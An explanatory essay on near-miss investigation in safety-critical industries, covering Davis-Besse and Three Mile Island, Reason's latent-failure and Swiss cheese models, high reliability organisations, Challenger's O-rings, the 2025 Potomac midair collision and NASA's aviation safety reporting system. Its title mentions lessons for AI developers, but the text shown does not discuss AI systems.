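# How Expert Teams Investigate Near Misses in Safety-Critical Work, and What AI Developers Can Learn

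## What near misses and latent failures are

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and space agencies investigate near misses because they can expose the same weaknesses as accidents, with far less harm. The methods they use draw on safety research that flourished in the 1980s and 1990s. A reactor accident in Pennsylvania prompted some of that research. Much the same sequence of events had occurred at a reactor in Ohio eighteen months earlier.

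### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant lost the flow of feedwater to its steam generator, which removes heat from the reactor's cooling water. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and coolant kept escaping through it.

The crew judged how much water was in the cooling system by the level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that keeps the system under pressure. In most leaks the level and the pressure fall together, but this leak was in the steam at the top of the tank. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system boiled and pushed the level up, so the gauge read high while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they shut off the emergency pumps that were injecting replacement water.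 After about twenty minutes, they worked out what had happened and closed a second valve, the block valve, to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at 9 per cent of full power, and nothing serious followed.

On 28 March 1979 the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted over two hours, much of the core was uncovered, and the metal cladding failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods. If they had left the pumps running, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

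People in at least three organisations had seen the danger, but nobody told the plants what their operators should do. Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated Davis-Besse. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, had analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and his analysis went to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety.

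Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that he watched the television news in disbelief that the operators at Three Mile Island had not known about the Davis-Besse event. He traces part of the failure to two memos inside Babcock & Wilcox. On 1 November 1977, an employee named Kelly wrote to his superiors describing how the Davis-Besse crew had stopped the injection, and asked for "thoughts" on some guidelines. Nine days later, a colleague named Walters replied that the crew had done what their training told them to do. Walters still assumed that level and pressure would move in the same direction during a leak. The manufacturer therefore had a report of what the operators did and, at some point, an outside analysis of why the gauge would mislead them, but apparently no one connected the two.

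Derivan has an obvious stake, since he was in charge when his crew made the same choice. But he counts about a dozen operators at two plants who all cut the injection and believed they were right, so carelessness is a poor explanation. A candidate who let the pumps fill the system would have failed the manufacturer's certification exam.

### The terms, and where they blur

| Term | Meaning | In the 1977 event |
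|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | An observation that departs from what the design, procedure or theory predicts, dangerous or not | The level rose while the pressure fell |
| Barrier | Anything meant to stop a hazard from becoming harm | The injection pumps; the block valve |
| Incident | An unwanted event that calls for a response, whether or not it caused harm | The event as a whole |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through chance or a remaining barrier | The event as a whole |
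| Precursor | An event or condition that forms part of a possible path to an accident | The stuck valve; the stopped pumps |
| Accident | An event that did cause serious harm | None here; Three Mile Island in 1979 |

Organisations define near misses differently. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration counts an event as a near miss if nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, but a slight shift in time or position could easily have changed that. Because this definition is based on luck, it fits a falling wrench that lands beside a worker better than it fits an error caught by a safeguard. Suppose a hospital marks the wrong knee for surgery and a final check of the records in the operating room catches the mistake. One hospital will file that as a near miss because the earlier checks failed, while another will decide that the system worked and file nothing.

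Davis-Besse escaped partly because closing the block valve worked as a barrier, though a late one, and partly because the plant happened to be at low power. An investigator who records only the valve closure will be falsely reassured.

Some events are both accidents and near misses. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs lost a wing and crashed in North Carolina. The crash was an accident, but it was also a near miss for a nuclear explosion, because a single switch was all that kept one of the bombs from detonating. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is harder to classify. The early-warning system reported incoming missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and broke protocol by not passing it on as an attack. No designed barrier held. Petrov's judgement might count as a barrier, but the procedure told him not to use it, so it seems more accurate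 to call the outcome luck and ask what would have happened on another officer's shift.

### Active and latent failures

The terms for the causes of such events come largely from the British psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes two ways people contribute to disasters. An active failure is an error or violation that has a harmful effect almost immediately. Pilots, train drivers and control-room crews commit most of them. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage can lie dormant for years until something else triggers it. It usually comes from people far from the controls, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. At Three Mile Island, the active failure was cutting the injection. The latent failures included the training that taught operators to cut it and the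 light that showed a signal instead of the valve's position.

Reason took his numbers from the American nuclear industry's own institute, which had analysed 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. It attributed 52 per cent of them to human performance, 33 per cent to design and 7 per cent to manufacturing. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43 per cent of the human performance causes, and failure to follow procedures made up 16 per cent. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of all the root causes.

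That figure looks like 16 per cent of 52 per cent, which would mean that only departures from procedure count as operator errors, while gaps in knowledge count as training failures. This is a defensible choice, but attributing operators' misjudgements to the operators themselves would give a larger number. The finding that most causes lay upstream of the control room would probably still hold, because design and paperwork account for so much of the total.

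Reason compared latent failures to pathogens resident in a body, which are harmless until they combine with stress or some other trigger. Each factor is necessary for the accident, but none is enough alone. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, an oversight by an overworked and undermanned crew under management pressure to keep to a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship trimmed nose-down. Nobody could have predicted that particular combination, but anyone could have found the understaffing and the tight schedule on any working day. Reason therefore thought safety staff would do better to look for latent failures than to pursue individual errors. Fixing the staffing removes a whole class of errors, most of which have not happened yet, while disciplining one crew member removes only one.

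Reason acknowledged that the metaphor would be worthless if latent failures could be identified only after the accident they had helped to cause. Any large organisation makes many imperfect decisions, and we identify the few that mattered with hindsight. Near misses partly address this problem because they expose a latent failure while there is still time to act on it, as Davis-Besse did. That case is limited evidence, though, because it is famous as a result of the accident that followed. Memos that raised equally serious concerns but were not followed by an accident are not in the history books, and a fair test of foresight would have to count them too.

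Reason later preferred the term "latent conditions", on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake at the time.

### The Swiss cheese picture

Reason's theory is best known as a drawing of cheese slices standing one behind another. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry from AHRQ, the US health-care research agency, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include the labelling of left and right on X-rays, the surgeon's signature on the correct site, and a second check in the operating room.

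Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the drawing behind the Swiss cheese model to an evening in 1987, when Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, later suggested the comparison to cheese, and Reason published the now familiar version in a medical journal in 2000.

The main limitation of the Swiss cheese model is that it suggests fixed layers that fail independently of one another, an objection raised by the engineer Nancy Leveson. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred demands and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If one mistaken belief lies behind all three, they can fail together nearly once in a hundred. Three Mile Island was closer to the second case. The manufacturer's misunderstanding of leaks in the steam space had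 shaped the simulator, the exam, the operators' judgement and Walters's reply to the one memo that might have exposed it. The model would show these as separate layers, although the same misunderstanding had weakened them all.

Other critics, including Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, object that the picture is static and linear, with a single arrow running through a system that actually keeps changing and feeding back on itself. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics attacked the 2000 cartoon and ignored Reason's earlier diagrams, one of which has a separate path from management decisions straight to the barriers, with no operator error needed. They also quote Reason's remark that he never intended the model to be scientific in the sense of being refutable. The reply is fair to Reason, but it doesn't help people who use only the cartoon. Larouzee and Le Coze report a 2005 survey of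 health professionals who were comfortable with the model, in which only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes and about half misread the arrow. The picture is a good reminder that accidents have several causes, but it gives investigators no method for finding them.

### High reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations had avoided disasters despite every opportunity to have them, rather than the usual question of why others had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts describes how she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, began by studying US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Organisations that run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than their risks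 would suggest became known as high reliability organisations.

One of their early findings was that these organisations ran by rank and written procedure on quiet days, but when the pace rose, the same people deferred to whoever had the relevant skill. Reason, drawing on the Berkeley fieldwork, describes air traffic controllers gathering behind a colleague whose screen had become crowded. They watched for danger points, pointed to them, hardly speaking, and left when the load eased.

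In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed the case studies and identified five habits, which Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises. Three concern how people handle trouble as it unfolds. Sensitivity to operations means keeping a shared, current picture of the front line. Commitment to resilience means building the capacity to contain surprises nobody planned for. Deference to expertise, which the 1999 paper called "underspecification of structures", means letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. The other two, preoccupation with failure and reluctance to simplify, bear most directly on near misses.

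Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse, however small, as evidence about the health of the whole system. It also means being wary of success, because a long run without accidents makes people less attentive and can lead to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the standard because nothing bad has come of it. The habit depends on people admitting their mistakes. In one of the paper's stories, a sailor on a carrier reports a lost tool, which grounds all the aircraft, and receives a commendation. In another, an engineer gets champagne for admitting to a costly error. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a training summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's later book by the Finnish transport agency Traficom, quotes the head of a children's intensive care unit on what the attitude requires: "to constantly entertain the thought that we have missed something".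 This is tiring to keep up, especially when the last accident happened long ago or to somebody else.

Every organisation has to ignore most of what it sees to get any work done, but a simplification can hide the thing that will hurt it. Reliable organisations are therefore reluctant to simplify. They deliberately keep some of the complexity by holding adversarial reviews and including people with different views. According to Traficom, staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced every way the plant could fail, and that they had not yet deduced every way it could fail. The second admission is more demanding because it concerns the analysis as well as the operating record. Walters believed that level and pressure move together, which was true of the leaks the manufacturer had analysed. Nobody had correctly deduced what would happen in the other kind of leak,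 which the Davis-Besse crew had just experienced.

The Berkeley researchers spent six months at Diablo Canyon from the autumn of 1989, with nearly complete access. They had not planned to study regulation, but the plant's dealings with its inspectors surprised them, because theories of regulation had led them to expect resistance or, at best, minimal compliance. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, report that a senior radiation-protection manager greeted NRC inspectors with a handwritten list of the plant's four or five most serious problems and invited them to check whether his solutions were working. They describe a plant that set itself standards above the regulator's and constantly searched for the root causes of its own errors. It did so even though each reactor brought in about $2.4 million a day, which made any halt to look into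 a problem expensive.

La Porte and Thomas caution that this one plant was not representative. More broadly, Roberts notes that most researchers in this field pick organisations that look reliable and then describe what they do. Less reliable organisations might do the same things, and without a comparison group nobody can tell. The Berkeley team also studied units, not whole companies. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded at San Bruno. Roberts lists that explosion among cases where organisations failed to operate reliably, so whatever the nuclear plant had learned did not protect the pipeline. Fieldwork of this kind also could not settle whether adopting the five habits lowers accident rates.

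### Perrow's and Sagan's objections

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the search for such habits could not succeed in the most dangerous systems. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) generalised from Three Mile Island. Some technologies are interactively complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Some are also tightly coupled, with steps that follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that no management could have foreseen or interrupted. He called such accidents "normal" because the system's structure produces them, even if they are rare.

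Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld answered that complexity and coupling are not fixed. People who pay close attention come to understand more of the complexity and find places to interrupt a process that looked unstoppable. Davis-Besse partly supports this, since its crew faced almost the same sequence as at Three Mile Island and stopped it after twenty minutes. It also counts against the claim that nobody could have foreseen that accident, because several people had more or less predicted it in writing. Perrow's best reply would be that a complex plant constantly produces odd events and worried memos, and that no one can tell beforehand which of them describes the next accident. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is a reason to find better ways of sorting warnings rather than to ignore them.

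The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of close calls with American nuclear weapons, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. He argued that an organisation learns from a near miss only if those involved report it truthfully and those who need the lesson hear it, and that politics and secrecy interfere with both. People who expect blame have reason to hide an event or describe it as a success, leaders have reputations to protect, and classification keeps one unit from hearing about another's close call. This argument does not depend on the physics of the system. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that reproduces Sagan's comparison, leaves open whether the reliable organisation is an achievable design or "more chimera than reality".

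The Diablo Canyon manager with his handwritten list is a counterexample to Sagan, at least for one plant in one period. The aftermath of Three Mile Island looks more like what Sagan described. Derivan believes that the official investigators understood the mistake made by the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and chose not to name it as the root cause. He thinks they did so partly because a lawsuit between the plant's owner and the manufacturer was coming, and partly because naming the mistake would have raised the question of what else the industry had gotten wrong. He offers this as speculation and has no document to prove it. The lawsuit began in 1982, and the parties settled in 1983, before the court had decided who was liable.

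## Why organisations read near misses as successes

None of the close calls that Sagan collected ended in a nuclear explosion. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that his collection can be read as evidence of either luck or robust defences. Any near miss can be read in both ways, and organisations tend to choose the reading that favours them. Because nothing bad happened, they conclude that the system is safe, although they may have been lucky.

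Psychologists call the broader habit outcome bias. People judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with the case of a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Participants rated the decision more highly when told the patient had lived than when told the patient had died, even though the doctor had the same information in both versions.

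A good outcome is still some evidence of safety. It is usually much weaker evidence than it feels.

### How little a clean record proves

Before the *Challenger* disaster in January 1986, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. Suppose that every flight carries the same chance *p* of a loss and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. To find the highest loss rate that such a record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

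(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

At 95 per cent confidence, 24 safe flights were compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12 per cent per flight.

The true rate could have been far below that ceiling. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the disaster, found that working engineers put the chance of a loss at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the clean record was almost no help in choosing between two figures a thousandfold apart. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100 with the same confidence, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row. The shuttle flew only 135 missions before it retired, two of which ended in disaster.

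The commission counted hot-gas damage to the seals between the segments of the booster rockets on seven of the 24 earlier flights. Only those seven flights tested whether a damaged seal would hold, and seven successes in seven trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 per cent.

### Challenger's O-rings

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the booster segments. The designers expected hot gas never to touch either ring, but it did. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance", spent years studying the records of what followed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, rather than breaking them to keep to the launch schedule as she had first suspected. In her account, they reached the disaster through a series of small, documented steps that looked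 reasonable.

| Flight | What engineers found | How they explained it | What they accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | A jet of gas had come through a hole in the protective putty | Flying on, since the ring had still sealed |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | More gas jets; analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test ring missing 0.095 inches still held pressure | Some erosion on future flights |
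| January 1985 | Soot had blown past the primary ring in two joints, after the coldest launch so far | Exceptional cold, unlikely to recur | Some gas getting past the primary ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the backup had eroded too | The leak test before the flight was too weak to expose a bad seal | A formal constraint on launching, which a manager waived before every later flight |

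None of these explanations was silly, and engineers had tests or calculations to support most of them. But each time, they compared the new damage with damage that earlier flights had survived, instead of with the original standard of no damage at all. On one flight, erosion reached a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a part designed not to erode has no safety factor once it starts eroding, because its designers have evidently misunderstood something.

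The backup ring made the damage easier to accept. Leveson and colleagues cite the launch decision as a case of over-reliance on redundancy. Decision-makers believed that the second ring would hold in the cold even if the first failed, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too. Although NASA had stopped classing the joint as redundant in 1982, people continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

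The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was mixed because soot had also got past a ring on one of the warmest flights. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The next morning, the boosters' joints were far colder than 53°F. One joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

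Vaughan mainly blames honest misjudgement. Jones (2019), a NASA employee, gives salesmanship a larger role in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*. He argues that over-optimistic advocacy for projects such as the shuttle distorted the engineering, and that the success of the Apollo moon landings seems to have left the agency overconfident and careless. The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Protecting managers from pressure should help if pressure was the main cause, but if they sincerely took survival as evidence of safety, they would have made much the same mistake without a schedule to meet.

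### Experiments with near misses

Experiments can help here because the participants have no launch of their own to defend. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. In the scenario, as later described in *Harvard Business Review*, a manager called Chris is under time pressure, so he skips a peer review and leaves a possible design flaw uninvestigated before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version, the flight goes well. In another, the flaw causes a problem, but the craft can keep sending data because of where the sun happens to be. In the third, the sun is in the wrong place and the mission is lost.

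Participants rated the lucky Chris about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the Chris who lost the spacecraft. Yet the lucky Chris and the failed Chris had made the same decisions and run into the same flaw, and only the position of the sun differed. The NASA staff showed the same pattern as the students, so working in the industry did little to prevent it.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. The researchers separate the risk that people calculate from the risk that they feel, and their results suggest that the near miss mainly lowered the felt risk. The riskier choice might be rational if people had instead learned something that lowered the calculated risk, as someone learns about their house when it comes through three storms. *Close encounters*, Dillon's later account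 for people who work on natural disasters, explains that a near miss changes how dangerous a hazard seems but leaves the estimate of its likelihood more or less unchanged. If that is right, better statistics will not do much to correct the error.

The way a near miss is described seems to matter more. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants had varying amounts of real experience with such hazards. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards and did less to protect themselves than people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

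Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" when people interpret it as evidence of safety, and "vulnerable" when they interpret it as a disaster that almost happened. The same event can often support both interpretations. If a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner may decide that the house is in a safe spot, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had stood a few metres to the left. People are more likely to see the event as a vulnerable near miss if there is some sign of actual harm, even to something else.

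Near misses do not always reassure people. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring more often than alarming. Dillon cites fieldwork by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Residents of South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, but this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached. Personality also affects how people interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures a person's tendency to find near misses reassuring or alarming. The scores predicted how people responded to a new near-miss scenario.

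Two competent colleagues can therefore disagree about whether the same event was a close call. Dillon treats it as an open question which view wins when such people decide together. This is a rather large gap, because groups make the decisions in most organisations.

### What airlines learned from

Real organisations could still do better than individuals in experiments, since they have safety departments and written procedures. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) checked this against American commercial aviation records in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. The study covered 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise, a Utah business newspaper. They statistically compared each airline with itself over time to see whether it had fewer accidents after particular kinds of experience.

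Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of danger, a group that covers much of ordinary flying. The international definition, which Georgetown McDonough quotes in its account of the study, includes any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected safety. The Daily Universe, a student newspaper at Madsen's university, lists congested taxiways and nuisance warnings among the events.

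Madsen and his colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity, and they may be right. But the study would have found the same result if there were little to learn from congested taxiways and nuisance warnings. Madsen cites research in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of flights. An airline could not investigate all of those errors thoroughly. The study shows that airlines respond to how alarming an event looks, but it can't show how many of the events that didn't look alarming contained a lesson.

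Managers also influence what people notice. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Madsen studied two decades of uncrewed NASA missions and found that the agency catalogued near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), begins its statement of probable cause with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and had put a helicopter route close to the approach path for the airport's runway 33. A helicopter flying at 200 feet along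 the east bank of the river would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal descent to that runway, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water.

The arrangement worked only because helicopter pilots kept clear of airplanes by eye. A pilot would report seeing the airplane, the controller would approve "visual separation", and the pilot then became responsible for avoiding it. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported seeing the jet but was almost certainly looking at something else.

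From October 2021 to December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of them, the gap was less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. None of these encounters ended in a collision. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, 85 encounters without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3.5 per cent per encounter, or nearly one collision a year at about 26 such encounters a year. The true rate was surely much lower, because earlier years had also been free of such collisions, but 39 months without one was poor evidence that the route was safe.

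The data sat in several places:

- **The FAA's air traffic organisation** had the radar tracks, the reports that controllers must file and many of the voluntary ones. It didn't routinely add up how often aircraft came close to each other.
- **PSA Airlines**, which operated the jet, had its own pilots' reports and the collision alerts that its cockpits had recorded. It had no access to the FAA's radar-based measures of proximity.
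- **The Army** took no part in the industry's data-sharing programme, did not ask the FAA for data and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Its own near-miss system held no reports from the Washington area.

Many helicopter crews never found out that they had been in a near miss, because the alert sounded only in the airliner. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off alerts.

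The FAA could see most of the evidence, so poor access does not explain everything. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport for review, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The FAA's definition of that term covers a possible collision at less than 500 feet, and its radar archive for 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 encounters at 500 feet or less on two helicopter routes. The NTSB found that the reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. Usually nobody had broken one if the helicopter pilot had accepted visual separation.

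Controllers did try to act. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in May 2013, controllers in the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that stretch of the route. Nothing came of the proposal, and members recalled getting little explanation from senior managers. The group then asked for warnings on the helicopter chart at the places where conflicts were most likely. The FAA refused because "hotspot" was a term for ground movements and did not fit the specification for that kind of chart. Meanwhile, the airport kept accepting more traffic than the tower could comfortably handle, and controllers got used to what one manager called making it work.

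NASA's shuttle engineers studied each anomaly and talked themselves into accepting it, whereas most of the organisations around Washington never counted the anomalies. In both cases, people left the arrangement alone because it had always worked.

### Telling a warning from noise

Sandman points out that after an accident, when investigators know which reports to look for, experts almost always find precursors that somebody missed. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened, makes those precursors look more obvious than they were. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this effect in a 1995 study about a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who judged the decision in advance, 24 per cent thought the city should pay, while 57 per cent of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city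 negligent for not paying.

The Washington figures support this objection. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 16,116 voluntary reports concerning the airport, and 85 of them described close calls with helicopters. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports over eleven years, and 90 of them, or about one in 1,900, described such close calls. The airport did not stand out on collision alerts either. Cockpit systems issued instructions to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally, which put the airport 114th among 257. PSA's worries about the airport concerned aircraft on the ground.

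The low alert rate is misleading, for a reason that anyone could have worked out beforehand. The cockpit system gives no instructions to climb or descend when an airplane is below 900 feet, because it would produce too many false alarms near the ground, and the dangerous crossing was below that height. Analysts did notice some risk further from the airport, where the alerts still worked. Before an organisation takes comfort from a lack of alerts, it can at least check that the system would have issued them in the conditions that matter.

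It also helps to write down in advance what would count as a surprise. In 1984 the shuttle engineers calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, but fourteen months later one lost 0.171 inches. Even without hindsight, this showed that the calculation had failed, or at least did not cover everything that could happen to a seal. The engineers found a separate explanation for that joint, which may well have been correct, and the shuttle kept flying.

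Another safeguard is to compare the worrying cases with the uneventful ones. On the night before the launch, the argument about temperature centred on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. An analyst who tries ten possible causes has about a 1 in 30 chance of finding a coincidence that striking. But the engineers had a physical reason to suspect the cold, since cold rubber is slower to spring back into a gap, and they had raised it before they knew the outcome.

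For aircraft, the equivalent is a fixed threshold that applies everywhere. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes aviation as an industry where people share an understanding, based on experience, of what a near miss is, such as two aircraft nearly colliding. The Washington collision suggests that this shared understanding is not enough. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them. The database would also show how many other airports cross the same threshold without a collision, and so how often the warning is false. Until someone has that number, it's hard to say how much of the Washington record should have alarmed someone reading it before the collision.

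How strong a warning must be to justify a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Delaying a shuttle launch was expensive and embarrassing, but much less bad than losing the crew. The precaution in Washington was milder. Only about 7 per cent of the airplanes landing from the south used runway 33, so even closing the helicopter route whenever that runway was in use would have caused modest disruption. Acting on the controllers' warning would have been worthwhile even if most such warnings turned out to be wrong. The FAA took that stretch of the route off its charts six weeks after the collision.

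## Reporting near misses and measuring how close they came

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and only just cleared the ground. The United pilots told their company, but it had no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). In April 1976, NASA and the FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that such information could be shared.

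Reporting systems collect far more events than anyone can investigate, so airlines and nuclear regulators score events by how close they came to an accident. This way, a dangerous event can rank above a more dramatic but less dangerous one.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff can file reports. According to the FAA, they can report events they only saw as well as ones they took part in. The FAA pays for the system and grants the legal protection, but NASA, which cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence, receives the reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, a notice from AOPA, the American private pilots' association, says the FAA arranged it this way because it recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules.

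A strip at the top of the report form identifies the reporter. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter for more detail. Many of them are retired aviation professionals, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts their combined flying time at more than 175,000 hours in over 90 types of aircraft. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. They then remove the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them. According to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and destroys the original report. The anonymous version can then go into a database that anyone can search.

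By September 2017, NASA (2017) had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued about 6,350 alerts, or roughly one for every 234 reports. Most reports are therefore more useful for later study than for issuing alerts.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The first is a federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), that stops the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still on them. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, perhaps from radar. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot meets four conditions:

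- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

Safety specialists call the principle behind such rules a just culture. It protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment, but not people who act recklessly or break rules on purpose. This partly answers Sagan's objection that people who expect blame will hide what happened. A complete amnesty might bring in more reports, but it would also protect pilots who should not be flying.

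The exclusion for accidents fits the principle poorly. If two pilots make the same inadvertent mistake and only one hits something, only the luckier pilot can have the waiver. A practical argument for the exclusion is that the NTSB investigates accidents anyway, so it does not need to persuade anyone to report them.

Anonymity also limits follow-up. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody can ask the crew new questions or tell the airline that its own procedure caused the trouble. I think anonymity is worth this limitation because it brings in reports that would otherwise not exist, but it makes ASRS better at finding types of hazard than at fixing a particular operator's problem.

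### Why report counts are not accident rates

Suppose crews at an airport have 1,000 close calls a year and report one in ten, which makes 100 reports. The next year the airport becomes safer and has only 500 close calls, but a campaign persuades crews to report three in ten, so the number of reports rises to 150. An official who tracked only the reports would wrongly conclude that the danger had grown by 50%.

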